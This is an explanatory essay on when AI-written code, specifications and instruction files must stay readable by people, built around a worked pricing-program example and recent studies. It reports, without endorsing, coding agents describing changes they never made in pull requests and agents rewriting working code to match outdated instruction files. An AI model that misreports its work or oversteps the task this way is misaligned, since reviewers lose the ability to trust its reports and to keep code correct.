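# When AI-generated artifacts must stay human-legible and when they need not

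## What an AI-written artifact is and what it means to understand one

AI systems now write programs, server configurations, contracts and company policies faster than people can read them. Each of these is an artifact, a lasting written output that does something or binds someone. The definition includes a hospital's rules on which staff may open a patient's file, whether a person or a model wrote them, but excludes a chat reply that its reader soon forgets.

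People have mostly assumed that artifacts should be readable because other people had to correct and extend them. *Does code quality still matter?* (2026) traces the whole notion of code quality to human cognition, since humans wrote the code and had to edit it, and then considers what follows if that stops being true. In *The Obsolescence of High-Level Code*, Di Santi (2026) asks more bluntly why generated code that a developer never reads should still be produced in a language such as Java or Python, which was designed with human readers in mind. Di Santi calls the question deliberately provocative and does not deny that reading source code is sometimes useful. The answer depends on what purpose reading the code served.

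### A program that prices an order

Di Santi built one of his experiments around a program that calculates the price of an online order, an example small enough to show all the parts. The specification is a statement of what the artifact must do, and people generate the artifact from it or check the artifact against it. Here, the program must add up the items and subtract a discount of 5% on orders of at least $1,000, 10% on orders of at least $5,000, or 15% on orders of at least $10,000. It must then add the sales tax of the buyer's jurisdiction, refuse the order if the jurisdiction is unknown, and round every half cent to the nearest even cent. For example, two items at $600 each, sold in California, come to $1,200. The discount is $60, the tax is 7.25% of the remaining $1,140, or $82.65, and the buyer pays $1,222.65.

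A generator is anything that turns a specification into an artifact, such as a compiler, a template engine or an AI model. Di Santi had the AI model GPT-5.6 Luna write the program in LLVM IR, a notation close to machine code that few programmers read easily. An oracle, which is a procedure outside the generator that determines whether an artifact passes, then tested the result. It ran each program on nine sample and boundary orders, four orders from unknown jurisdictions and 1,000 random orders, and compared the results with the correct ones. In Di Santi's notation, the specification is *S* = (*R*, *C*, *I*, *T*, *O*), which stands for requirements, contracts (conditions that must always hold, such as subtotal − discount + tax = total), interfaces, tests and operational objectives such as speed. The generator *G* maps *S* to an artifact *A*, and the most anyone may then claim is that *V*(*A*,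 *S*) = PASS, where *V* is the oracle.

Verification is checking an artifact against a stated specification, by tests or by proof. A $2.00 order in California owes 14.5 cents of tax. Under the even-cent rule the program must charge 14 cents, so a program that charges 15, using the rounding most people learn at school, fails verification. Validation is checking that the specification itself describes what people want, including whether the shop should round this way at all. A program can easily pass verification when its specification is wrong. Di Santi's specification has all amounts in the smallest unit of the currency and applies one table of discount thresholds to every order. The lowest threshold, 100,000 units, is therefore $1,000, 100,000 yen or 100 Bahraini dinars. This does no harm while the tax table lists only American and European jurisdictions, but if the shop opened in Bahrain,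 every generated program could pass a faithful oracle and still give discounts that nobody intended.

### Machine code and GeneXus

Programmers have stopped reading a layer of code before. Backus, who led the IBM team behind Fortran, recalled in *The History of Fortran I, II, and III* (1978) that until 1954 almost all programmers wrote machine code or assembly language, a thin notation for machine instructions. Fortran's compiler translated mathematical formulas into those instructions. The skepticism Backus describes was mostly about speed. Earlier "automatic programming" systems had slowed the machine by a factor of five or ten, and his team thought Fortran's acceptance would be in serious danger if its output ran only half as fast as hand-written code.

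Assembly programmers also worried about control and trust, according to Haldar's *When Compilers Were the 'AI' That Scared Programmers*. They asked how they could trust what was happening in code they had not written themselves, and compilers eased the worry in part by printing diagnostics and listings. Haldar reports that a 1958 survey found the Fortran compiler had produced over half of the code running on IBM computers. He thinks the present quarrel over AI-written code follows exactly the same pattern. He may well be right about how programmers feel, but the comparison is a poorer guide to what people can safely leave unread, as a second precedent helps to show.

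GeneXus, a development tool that the Uruguayan engineers Breogán Gonda and Nicolás Jodal released at the end of 1989, moved the reader up one more level. Its users described a business, and the tool wrote the software. *Knowledge-Based Development* (Gonda and Jodal, 2007) works through the example of an invoice, which is described by a list of fields, some rules (reject the invoice if the customer's debt exceeds the credit limit) and some formulas (the total is the subtotal less the discount plus the tax). The tool used this model to design the database and write the programs, at first in COBOL or RPG and later in Java or C#.

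The first version of GeneXus generated 70% of the programs that an application needed and left users to write the rest. According to *Evolution of Genexus Objectives Toward the Fourth Dimension* (Gonda and Jodal, 2009), when a database changed, GeneXus could automatically rework its own programs, but not programs that people had written or altered by hand. Users concluded that they must never modify a generated program, and pressed the company to generate everything, which it did from 1992. This is the vendor's own history, and it flatters the product. To reach 100%, GeneXus had to add a procedural language in which users spelled out steps, so they still wrote and read something much like code, but no longer read the programs generated from it.

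This was tolerable because the generator was fixed. The tool's makers had decided in advance what each element of the model meant, so they understood the translation even though users did not. The same model always produced the same program, so a translation mistake would tend to affect many customers in the same way, and the vendor could fix it once for all of them. Mechanical Orchard's *Maintainable for whom?*, a software company's blog essay, gives a similar reason why people trust compilers, which are deterministic and open to verification. A few compilers come with proofs of correctness, and some industries qualify code generators before use.

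An AI model provides neither of these assurances. It can produce a different program from the same specification on each run, and each program may contain its own mistakes. Di Santi names two resulting problems. The generator can violate the specification unnoticed, since nobody reads the output, and the specification, now partly in ordinary language, may omit something important. Forcing the model to return identical output for identical input would not solve these problems, because the output would still not follow from any published rule about what each phrase of the specification means. Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026), in *Djinnlang*, try to restore a compiler's assurances by accepting only specifications that allow exactly one output for each input and using a verifier to check the AI's work.

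### What human-legible means

An artifact is human-legible if a competent person, with reasonable time and tools, can work out what it does and why.

A competent person is someone who knows the subject and the notation. Someone with no training in numerical methods will not manage to improve an optimization program even if its code is clean, but that is not a defect in the code. Reasonable tools include search, debuggers and programs that translate machine code back into something readable. Reasonable time matters because AI models write so much. A compiler engineer could probably understand the pricing program in LLVM IR in an afternoon, but nobody could do the same for a whole bank's software. Even well-written code stops being legible in this sense when there is far more of it than its readers have time to read.

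Knowing why a program does something can require information that is not in the program. A reader of the pricing program can see that it rounds a tax of 14.5 cents to 14, but the reason, which is to match common accounting practice, appears only in the specification. Without the specification, the reader cannot tell whether the rounding was deliberate or accidental. The computer scientist Peter Naur thought that programmers hold this kind of knowledge and that the text never fully contains it.

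Human-legible is also a statement about what a person *could* do. An artifact may satisfy it for years without a single reader.

### Readable text, understanding and explanation

Most discussions of readable code focus on surface features such as names, layout and function length. By that standard, AI models do reasonably well. *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (2026) found that AI-generated code was broadly comparable to human-written code in overall readability but had different kinds of problems. Merino, Ghafari and Nierstrasz (2026), in *Towards Actionable Visualization*, are more cautious. Old code that nobody can follow any more was at least clear to someone once. AI-written code, they argue, is readable as a side effect of training on human examples, so its clarity can vary between fragments, and a program can work correctly while its structure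 stays opaque.

People can read clear text and still not understand it. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested this on 54 computer science students, who had up to 50 minutes to build a web page for a variant of tic-tac-toe. Some used a coding agent, an AI system that edited the code directly, showed them each edit to accept or reject, and summarized what it had done. The others used a chatbot that supplied only short generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent users built more accurate pages, and faster, but scored much lower on twelve questions about their own programs (Cohen's *d* above 0.8, conventionally a large effect). When all the students then had to extend their programs without the agent, the agent users scored only slightly higher, and that lead reversed once the researchers adjusted for the better code they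 had started from.

Half of the questions tested recall, and the students answered without the full code in front of them, so the experiment does not show that the agent's code was hard to understand. The code was legible and came with explanations, but the students had not taken it in. Given an hour, many of them might have mastered it. The agent ran on GPT-4.1, an old model by now, but a stronger one would not obviously have made them read more closely.

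One reply is that nobody needs to remember how an artifact works if they can get an explanation whenever they want one. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (Akbar, Challen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of about seventy computing educators, where one idea raised was to keep code in a form made for models and translate it into something readable only when a problem arises. Merino and colleagues likewise expect developers to call up a picture of a system for each question and then discard it. This approach is attractive and takes little effort, but it relies on somebody noticing that there is a question to ask. For example, a shop may undercharge tax by a cent on every tenth order for years before anyone wants an explanation.

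The explanation also has to be true. Suppose the owner of the shop asks a model why the tax on a $2.00 order is 14 cents and not 15, and the model answers that the program drops fractions of a cent. That answer is plausible and fits this order, but it is false. On a $6.00 order the tax comes to 43.5 cents, which the program rounds to 44, whereas a program that dropped fractions would charge 43. Only someone who tried the explanation on a second order would find the error. A false explanation that sounds right can do damage, because people may trust a system more after reading it. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) distinguishes trust from understanding because trust can rise when understanding does not.

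In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) examined 23,247 pull requests by coding agents. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared program, with a description for the reviewers. In 406 cases, or 1.7%, the description was seriously inconsistent with the code, most commonly because it listed changes that the agent had not made. Reviewers accepted 28% of these requests, compared with 80% of the others, so they often sensed that something was wrong. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that, on one measure of similarity in meaning, agents' descriptions matched their code changes about as closely as people's did (0.94 against 0.93 on average). The two findings are compatible, because a description that lists four real fixes and one imaginary one will still closely resemble the code, even though the imaginary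 fix is harmful. A rate of 1.7% is tolerable for routine changes, but less so for someone who cannot tell which descriptions are wrong and does not intend to look at the code.

### Who has to understand it, and for what

The definition leaves open who the competent person is, and different people need different things. The author of an artifact, or whoever asked a model for it, wants to know that it matches the request. A maintainer has to change it later, often without having met the author. An auditor has to judge it for someone else and may see it only once. A person affected by it, such as the customer who pays the bill or a nurse locked out by an access rule, usually doesn't want to read code but may want to know which rule produced the result.

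An artifact can be legible to some of these people and not to others. At the workshop that Akbar and colleagues describe, the instructor of a programming course for 700 students said she had graded AI-assisted projects on written explanations and short videos. When she later opened the code, she saw at once that it did not meet the specification. She doubted that her teaching assistants could have seen this without considerable training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists deployers, operators, users and affected outside parties among those to whom an AI agent's decisions should be legible. It also distinguishes legibility from auditability, which is whether someone can reconstruct what the agent did. The distinction is about agents' decisions, but it applies reasonably well to artifacts too. A complete log of every price the shop charged would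 let an auditor reconstruct each bill, but it would not help a customer understand why hers was so high.

Across these readers, reading does five jobs:

1. It finds errors. A reviewer going through the tax routine may notice that it rounds halves upward.
2. It checks that the intent was right. The same reviewer may stop at the discount table and ask what happens in yen.
3. It makes the next change safe. Someone who adds a sixth jurisdiction needs to know what else in the program depends on the first five.
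4. It helps to diagnose failure. When bills come out wrong on a Saturday night, somebody has to trace the fault from the symptom to its cause.
5. It lets affected people contest a result. A customer who thinks the shop has overcharged her needs the rule that it applied and the figures that went in.

One text may not serve all five equally well. The specification is probably better than any program for checking intent, and this was true before AI models wrote either. Diagnosis is harder to do without reading the program, because the fault may lie where the program departs from its specification.

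### The dispute over unreadable code

Some people argue that AI-written code need not stay readable to humans. Models now write tidy functions with sensible names because they learned from people who did. Chess and Go programs also started by imitating human play, but after training against themselves they found moves that grandmasters struggle to explain. Proponents expect code to change in the same way as developers train models for results rather than resemblance to human work. People would then study programs from the outside, by experiment, much as physicists study matter. Proponents think people would lose little, because AI tools would establish correctness, speed and safety, and the model that wrote a program could always analyze or change it later. On this view, adding comments and clear structure for human maintainers would be wasted effort.

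The comparison with chess is weaker than it looks. The rules of chess completely define winning, so a program that trains against itself has a perfect oracle, and its moves can be arbitrarily strange. The pricing program's oracle could not detect a discount table that fails in another currency, and most software is far less well specified than that program. Recalling the model is not a full substitute for a legible program either, because the model may give the explanation about dropped fractions. High-level languages also have uses beyond human readability. *Which programming language is best suited for LLM-based generation?* (2026) points out that machine code is not portable from one kind of processor to another. This matters less to anyone who keeps the specification and generates a new program for each kind of processor, though each new program then has to be checked against the oracle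 again.

Di Santi defends a more modest version, in which people need not keep and maintain source code as long as they maintain a specification and an external oracle. In some domains, human-maintained code will still be necessary or legally required. He expects poor structure and missing comments to stop mattering in code that only machines read, and a new burden, "specification debt", to replace them as specifications become obsolete or contradict what people want.

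Others hold that people must remain able to audit what AI models write. Mechanical Orchard is sympathetic to unreadable code as a thought experiment but lists several difficulties. Tests cover only what somebody decided to test. When a system fails in production, people still have to debug it and answer for it, and familiar code lets teams, auditors and new maintainers see what it does instead of trusting a black box. There is also a safety argument. As models improve, fewer people will be able to catch a bad solution by knowing a better one, so someone needs to be able to follow the solution itself and intervene. Training may not produce such readable code by default, because it is fairly easy to reward a model for code that passes tests and much harder to reward it for code that a person can build on.

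The finding by Balepur and colleagues is a problem for this side, because legible code protects nobody if its owners accept every edit without reading it. One might answer that legibility is still worth keeping as an option, since an auditor may need to read the code after an accident even if its owners never did. But keeping code legible takes reviewers' time and may make programs slower, and some software teams have already decided it isn't worth it and forbid human code review altogether.

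Both camps accept that people may read one text while the computer runs another. Di Santi still wants people to formulate the requirements, choose the constraints, weigh the evidence and step in when validation falls short, and the defenders of auditability do not ask anyone to read compiled machine code. They disagree about how much people must know about the step between the two texts before this is safe. GeneXus users knew almost nothing about that step, but the vendor knew all of it, so GeneXus does not settle the question for a generator that nobody understands that fully.

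## Regenerated and accumulating artifacts

Suppose the shop in the pricing example starts selling in Texas. Its programmer can add a line to the tax table in the specification and have an AI model write the whole program again, or she can give the model the existing program and ask it to add Texas. The two programs may price every order identically, but how each was made determines what somebody will need to be able to read a year later.

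A generator makes a regenerated artifact afresh from its specification at each change. In symbols, version *n* is

*A*ₙ = *G*(*S*ₙ),

where *S*ₙ is the current specification and *G* is the generator. People keep an accumulating artifact and edit it, so that each version builds on the last:

*A*ₙ = *E*(*A*ₙ₋₁, *r*ₙ),

where *r*ₙ is the latest request ("add Texas") and *E* is the editor, either a programmer or a coding agent. After three changes an accumulating artifact is *E*(*E*(*E*(*A*₀, *r*₁), *r*₂), *r*₃), so it depends on the original and on every request since, in order. Few teams keep all of that. To replace a regenerated artifact they need only the current specification and a generator.

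When *G* is an AI model, whose output can vary from run to run, the formula is better read as a list of what may influence the result. In *Where Did the Variability Go?*, Tërnava (2026) gives a longer list: a specification, a chosen set of features, a prompt template and a particular language model. Tërnava deliberately leaves out existing code.

Di Santi makes this absence a rule. The only authority for each program is a frozen, versioned specification, never an earlier implementation. He followed this rule when he had a model write ten pricing programs, none based on another. When the requirements change from *S*₀ to *S*₁, the generator writes *A*₁ from *S*₁, and *A*₁ may share no structure with the program it replaces. A team may still regenerate only the part of a large system that a change affects, provided that it makes the change in the specification. If an old program rounds half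 cents upward and the specification requires rounding them to even, the specification takes precedence, even if the program has run for ten years without a complaint.

### Lifespan, stakes and authorship

People often draw a similar-looking distinction between code that matters and code that does not. *Disposable Code Is Here to Stay*, an essay from the software observability company Honeycomb, separates disposable code, which people generate, use and throw away, from durable code, which runs banks, airlines and power plants. The essay is right that the difference doesn't depend on whether a person or a model wrote the code. But it groups together long life, high stakes and careful maintenance, none of which determines whether an artifact is regenerated or accumulating.

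Neither an artifact's lifespan nor its stakes show whether it is regenerated or accumulating. A regenerated program can run for years if nobody changes its specification, while a spreadsheet that five people edit and then delete within a week is accumulating. *Spec-Driven Development* (Piskala, 2026) describes how automotive engineers build control algorithms in Simulink, a graphical modeling tool, test them by simulation and generate certified C code that nobody edits by hand. That code is regenerated, even though people could die if it failed. A hobby website that an agent has patched forty times is accumulating, even though few people would notice if it broke.

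Authorship is also a misleading guide to whether an artifact is regenerated or accumulates. Compilers regenerated programs long before AI models could write any, and a coding agent that edits a shared program produces accumulating code. Tërnava examined ten "vibe-coded" programs, which AI had written from descriptions in ordinary language. Six had no command-line options and the other four had 45 in total, whereas the long-lived video encoder x264 has 184. Size explains only part of this difference, since a standard word-counting utility of about 800 lines, smaller than eight of the ten programs, has eight options. In generating the programs, the model had fixed choices that programmers usually leave to users. An author who kept the description can change those choices there. Otherwise, the program may be the only record of what its author wanted, and later changes will have to accumulate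 in the program itself.

Treude (2026) asks in *Disposable Implementations* whether an implementation can become disposable while the system it supports remains durable. For example, a payment service might run for twenty years on a hundred successive programs. In Honeycomb's essay, the author would trust code that has run in production for two years over any new code, whatever tests the new code had passed. This is a good reason to hesitate before treating code as disposable, because editing in small steps preserves most of that record of use, while regeneration discards it each time, a loss that matters more as the stakes rise.

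### The deletion test

People can find out which kind of artifact they have by imagining that they delete it and asking what they would lose. The software developer Chad Fowler proposes this in *The Deletion Test*, an essay in the series The Phoenix Architecture. He writes that code "becomes precious when it is the only place knowledge lives." A team that deletes its program and generates another needs some way to decide whether the new one is correct. If the team would rely on the old code for this, that code has been serving as its specification, test suite and documentation.

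The pricing program passes the test easily because its specification and oracle would both survive, but an old accounting system fails because nobody has written down its rules. Many systems contain both kinds of component. The Phoenix Architecture also applies the test to single components, so a shop could regenerate its pricing program while continuing to edit everything around it.

In *The Phoenix Primitives* (2026), Fowler names four things that must survive deletion, using a module that takes card payments:

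- **The specification** describes the behavior: charge a card, handle refusals, report what happened in a stated format.
- **The evaluations** are runnable checks that every implementation must pass.
- **The boundary** is the set of interfaces and data formats on which neighboring services depend.
- **The provenance record** shows which version of the specification produced the program, which evaluations it passed and what prompted the change.

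Fowler's claim that nobody could regenerate a working system if any one of them were missing is too strong for the provenance record. The shop could generate a good pricing program without knowing why it had generated the last one, but it would struggle to investigate a failure. In Fowler's own example, the record shows that a team generated a program from version 2.3 of a specification but checked it with evaluations written for version 2.1, which explains how a fault got through.

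In *Regenerative Software*, Chad Fowler argues that AI has made code so cheap to produce that preserving it no matter what is irrational, and that teams should instead treat interfaces, behavior and evaluations as permanent. Fowler has an interest in the idea's success, because he has written a book on regenerative software and invests in technology companies as a partner at BlueYard Capital, according to Heavybit's *Ep. #11, Durable Systems, Disposable Code with Chad Fowler*.

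Treude has also given one of the better arguments against deleting too readily. *The Implementation Remembers* (2026) describes odd retries, strange checks and a timeout that has to be 17 seconds for a reason that only a departed employee knew. Many of these are responses to past accidents, and a model that tidies the code may remove them. Treude imagines a replacement that passes every acceptance check but lacks a retry safeguard that engineers added after a failure and never documented. The deletion test can miss such safeguards because it relies on people remembering what they would lose.

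*The Code of Theseus* (Sas, Mitrović and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a coding agent could rebuild software from design documents after the original code was deleted. AI models wrote the documents for existing libraries, using a map of how the parts depended on one another and files such as the README. The agent then rebuilt 29 Python libraries from these documents, the names that the tests needed and 30% of the tests. When the only document was a statement of the library's purpose, the rebuilt libraries passed 33.7% of the remaining tests. Adding requirements and an architecture document raised this to 35.8%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

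The agent used up its allowance of 1,000 steps in 69% of the runs and passed only about half of the tests it could see, so a stronger agent would probably do better. The documents were also reconstructed from an outline, not kept by the libraries' developers as they made decisions. For these reasons, the results don't show that two thirds of each library existed only in its code. The comparison between the two sets of documents is more informative. The fuller set made the organization of the new code noticeably more like the original but barely changed how well the code worked. This suggests that a team could have a good description of a program's design and still lack what it would need to replace the program.

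Regeneration worked on one small module. Treude reports that Bartz-Beielstein deleted 239 lines from a forecasting library and had Claude Opus 5.5 rebuild them three times from records of their purpose, decisions, interface and evaluations. All three versions passed the 37 evaluations. The records ran to 805 lines, more than three times as long as the deleted code.

### Three levels of specification

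Many teams now write a specification before asking AI for code, and call this spec-driven development. Böckeler (2025), in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, found three different practices under that name.

| Level | What happens after the first version | Later versions of the program |
|---|---|---|
| Spec-first | The team discards the specification or lets it go out of date | *A*ₙ = *E*(*A*ₙ₋₁, *r*ₙ) |
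| Spec-anchored | The team keeps the specification and edits it alongside the code | *A*ₙ = *E*(*A*ₙ₋₁, *r*ₙ), with *S*ₙ edited to match |
| Spec-as-source | People edit only the specification | *A*ₙ = *G*(*S*ₙ) |

Only spec-as-source projects regenerate their code from the spec. A spec-first project also generates its initial code from a spec, *A*₀ = *G*(*S*₀), but after that people keep only the code up to date. In a spec-anchored project, people edit both the spec and the code. Tests can reveal that the two disagree, but somebody still has to decide which one is right.

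Of the three tools that Böckeler tried in 2025, only Tessl, then in private beta, was exploring spec-as-source. It put a comment at the top of each program file warning people not to edit the file. GitHub described the specifications in its spec-kit tool as living documents, but the tool created a separate branch for each one, which suggested to her that a specification lasted only as long as a single change request. On a Thoughtworks podcast eight months later, she said that "spec" could still mean anything from a more elaborate prompt to fifty files. Asking which files a team edits to change a program's behavior is therefore more useful than asking whether the team is spec-driven.

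Free-software licenses have long defined source code in much the same way. The GNU General Public License defines it as "the preferred form of the work for making modifications to it." This definition depends on how people use a text, not on its notation. A vendor that provided the Java generated by GeneXus, but not the model behind it, would arguably have withheld the source, however readable the Java was. Piskala likewise concludes that under spec-as-source the specification in effect becomes the source code.

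The license's definition covers only part of what makes a text authoritative. People also consult an authoritative text to settle what was agreed, and that text may not be the one they prefer to edit. A company may generate all its contracts from one template, but each customer is bound by the wording of the contract she signed.

### The argument that legibility follows decisions

The deletion test suggests a general answer to the question of what people must be able to read:

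1. People must be able to read whatever holds decisions recorded nowhere else.
2. In regeneration, the specification and its checks hold those decisions. In accumulation, the artifact holds them.
3. Therefore people must be able to read the specification and checks of a regenerated artifact, and the text of an accumulating one.

A decision here means a choice between results that somebody might care about. Rounding half cents to the nearest even cent is a decision, but the order in which a program loads two numbers into memory usually is not. Without this limit, the first premise would be absurd, because it would apply to thousands of such details in every program.

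The argument for the first premise is that people cannot reconsider, correct or answer for a decision if they cannot find out what it was. They might ask an AI model, but they would need a readable text to check its answer against. A deeper objection is that a legible text is not enough, which follows from Naur's view that no text fully contains what programmers know. This does not refute the premise, which claims only that legibility is necessary. It counts more against the hope that a team can replace its program and all its programmers as long as it keeps the specification.

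The first premise also leaves out the diagnosis of failures. A mistake is not a decision, and no specification records it. The argument still shows that certain texts must be legible, but not that the others may be illegible. That would require a further premise, that people can find and repair every error that matters without reading the generated program.

It is easy to overlook that disposable code may still need checking. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that reviewers audit the specification instead of every line of the generated code, because the code is disposable and an error in the specification will recur in every version. The second reason is a good one for reading the specification. The first shows only that nobody needs to preserve the code, which can still overcharge customers until somebody replaces it.

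The second premise can be challenged from both sides. When a program is regenerated, the generator makes the choices that the specification leaves open. Di Santi's specification requires each line of an order to have a quantity of at least one, but does not define how the program should handle a zero. One generated program might reject the order, and another might price the line at nothing. Suppose the shop's website sends a zero whenever a customer removes an item from the basket. Removing items could work for a year and then fail after the next regeneration, even though both programs satisfied the specification. The open choices can be much larger. On the Thoughtworks podcast, Böckeler said that when the specification was vague enough, the AI had decided for itself whether to add a database.

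Nobody had decided how the program should treat a zero, so at first there was no decision to lose. But once the website relied on the behavior, the shop had a requirement that existed only in the generated program. In his general instructions, Di Santi asks the model to state any assumption in a comment in the program. This is better than leaving it unstated, but it puts the assumption in a text he thinks nobody needs to read. *AssumptionMiner* (2026) describes a more promising tool, which lists the assumptions behind a generated program, links each one to the code it affects and lets a developer change the assumption. If the team then copies the assumption into the specification, the second premise becomes true of that assumption.

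An artifact that accumulates changes contains the results of both decisions and accidents, usually without the reasons for either. A reader can see that a timeout is 17 seconds but not whether 16 would work. An accumulating artifact therefore needs a record of reasons as well as clear code. Some of those reasons may survive in old messages or descriptions of earlier changes.

Keeping a specification legible can be hard. Treude quotes Servile's warning that sufficiently precise specifications "start looking suspiciously like code." Böckeler found the files that spec-kit produced so repetitive that she would rather have reviewed the code. Another tool, Kiro, turned one small bug into four "user stories" with sixteen acceptance criteria. If a team replaces a readable program with an unreadable specification, its decisions become harder to find.

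### Hard cases

**Generated files patched by hand.** New York raises its sales tax, and an engineer changes the rate directly in the generated pricing program. The program is now *E*(*G*(*S*ₙ), *r*), an edit of a generated text. It holds a decision recorded nowhere else, so under the argument, people must be able to read it. The specification and the oracle that the shop derived from it still have the old rate. The patched program would therefore fail verification even though it charges the right tax, and the next regeneration would restore the old rate and pass.

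GeneXus users avoided this by never touching generated programs. Piskala describes a softer rule that confines hand-written code to marked extension points. Only those parts then accumulate and must stay legible. Server administrators faced the same problem earlier. *Phoenix Server* explains that tools that re-apply a configuration to a running machine correct only the settings they control, whereas rebuilding the machine removes other stray changes too. Regularly regenerating a program likewise removes a stray patch soon, while somebody still remembers making it.

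Data in a database can outlive the program that uses it. A shop can replace its pricing program in minutes, but it cannot regenerate last year's orders. Di Santi calls the loss of unstated structural choices that stored data depends on "Regeneration Amnesia". His experiments did not test for it, because neither example program stores anything.

Suppose one generated program stores the discount on the $1,200 order as a percentage, 5, and its replacement reads discounts as amounts in cents. Both programs meet the specification, which does not cover how discounts are stored. When the customer returns the goods, the new program treats the 5 as five cents and calculates that she paid $1,286.95. She actually paid $1,222.65, so the shop refunds $64.30 too much.

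The formula for regeneration is incomplete when data accumulates. Each version of the data is converted from the previous one, *D*ₙ = *M*ₙ(*D*ₙ₋₁), where *M*ₙ is the conversion that the change requires. Di Santi proposes that the generator should read the existing database structure and write the conversion script along with the new program, as GeneXus did, but he regards checking these scripts as an open problem when the generator is an AI model. People need to be able to read the database structure and know what each field means. They should probably read the conversion script too, because its mistakes remain in the data even though the script runs only once and nobody keeps it.

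**Regeneration with the old version in view.** For larger programs, Tërnava proposes "anchored regeneration", in which the model receives the existing code and the change to the specification, then makes a targeted update so that unrelated code stays the same. In symbols, this is *A*ₙ = *G*(*S*ₙ, *A*ₙ₋₁). Tërnava did not try it because the example programs were too small to need it.

Whether this counts as regeneration depends on whether the old code only saves effort or also determines what the new program should do. A team can find out by generating a second program without the old code. If the team would accept either program, the old code only saved effort. If the second program lacks something the team wants, the old code contained a decision that should have been in the specification. This test would reveal the zero-quantity rule, provided that somebody tried a quantity of zero.

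A complete rewrite can fail this test. Treude describes a company that replaced 86 interlinked services, about half a million lines of code, with a single program that agents wrote in another language. The old code, bugs included, served as the specification. Under Di Santi's rule, this was not regeneration, because the earlier implementation was the authority for the later one.

**The specification also accumulates.** Someone who adds Texas to the tax table edits the previous specification, so *S*ₙ = *E*(*S*ₙ₋₁, *r*ₙ), and the program is *G*(*E*(*S*ₙ₋₁, *r*ₙ)). Generating the specification from a higher-level text would only move the edits to that text. At best, then, regeneration confines accumulation to a text that is shorter and closer to what people care about.

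Whether an artifact is regenerated or accumulating therefore depends on its relation to the text it is produced from. The specification must meet every requirement for accumulating artifacts, including a record of reasons. This is harder when an AI model also writes the specification, as is now common. If nobody reads what the model wrote, the team has an authoritative text whose decisions no person has made or examined.

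Coding agents start every session by reading an instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, where developers record how the project works and what the agent should do. Böckeler distinguishes these files from specifications because they apply to every task rather than to one feature. They are part of the generator's input, but nobody regenerates them.

In *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, Chakrabarti (2026) traced 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 projects. On average, the number of instructions in a file more than tripled over the file's lifetime. Chakrabarti's explanation is that anyone can add an instruction, but nobody can safely delete one without knowing why it is there. Testing instructions one at a time does not solve this. If two of them prevent the same mistake, each looks unnecessary while the other remains, and the mistake returns when both are deleted.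 A full check would have to try every combination of instructions, about 550 billion for the median file of 39. Older instructions were also less likely to be deleted than newer ones, which fits the reasons for instructions being lost better than instructions going out of date.

In an accompanying experiment, AI models maintained a set of instructions over 51 rounds and had to infer hidden requirements from failures. Without comments, they ended up with 211% more instructions than a reference set. When they could add comments recording why they had added each instruction, they ended up with 1.4% more. Both versions met only 44% of the requirements, so the comments reduced the number of instructions but did not make them more effective. In the real projects, developers had recorded a reason for just 0.9% of instructions.

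Other instruction files hardly change at all. *Agent READMEs* (2025) found that developers had modified 59% to 67% of such files more than once. But *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a survey of 441 company projects in which 73.8% of AI configuration files never changed after the day they were added. The code around them did change, so a file may still contain the old rule for reporting errors after a team has switched its programs to a new one.

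To test how agents handle outdated instructions, Xu and Wu built 40 small projects in which the code consistently followed one convention and the instruction file specified another. They had two agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, add a feature to each project. The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's own tests then failed in 17 of those.

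In these projects the code held the current decision, but the agents deferred to the file. Both the code and the file must be legible because somebody has to notice that they disagree and know which is newer. Xu and Wu found that adding one sentence telling agents to prefer existing code to documentation raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. But in their experiment the file was always the outdated text. If a team had just written a new rule and not yet changed its code to match, the same sentence would lead agents to keep writing code the old way.

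## How far a specification fixes what is generated from it

A team can discard a regenerated program without loss only if every decision in it is also in its specification or checks. One way to test this is to have a generator write several programs from the same specification, without seeing the earlier ones, and compare what they do. If they differ in a way that somebody cares about, the specification left that choice open. If they agree, the specification may have determined the behavior, or the generator may have filled a gap in it the same way each time.

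### Twenty programs from two specifications

Di Santi also ran this test on a second specification, for authorization. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote ten programs from it in LLVM IR, as it had for pricing, and each program decides whether a person may read, change or approve a given resource. The specification has nine rules covering four people. For example, Bob may read the quarterly report from the corporate network but may never change it. A rule that denies a request overrides any rule that allows it, and the program must refuse any request that no rule covers.

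The oracle ran 1,013 cases on each pricing program and 1,020 on each authorization program, and all twenty programs passed every case. A model can evidently write working low-level code from a short, careful specification many times over. But ten programs of each kind are a small sample. If a fraction *p* of the pricing programs that the model might write would fail, then ten in a row will pass with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁰. That probability is still 5% when

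*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26.

Ten passes out of ten are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 26% among generated programs. Di Santi acknowledges that ten runs limit the rate only loosely. Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 300 programs, all passing. The thousand cases per program do not lower it, because they test the same program repeatedly. They limit each program's own failure rate to about 0.3% of orders like the random ones tested.

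The bound also covers only the failures that the oracle can detect. Four people, three resources, three actions, three networks and 24 hours give just 2,592 valid authorization requests, which a computer could try in seconds. The 1,000 random requests covered at most two fifths of them. The specification also requires at least fourteen hand-picked requests, but the results list twelve. This discrepancy is probably harmless, but the twenty passes can't confirm that.

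### A cent that depends on one sentence

One sentence in the pricing specification, the rule for rounding half cents to even, decides the last cent of the bill on a California order with a subtotal of 123,450 cents ($1,234.50):

| Amount in cents | Halves to even | Halves up |
|---|---|---|
| Discount (5% is 6,172.5) | 6,172 | 6,173 |
| Discounted subtotal | 117,278 | 117,277 |
| Tax at 7.25%, rounded | 8,503 | 8,503 |
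| Total | 125,781 | 125,780 |

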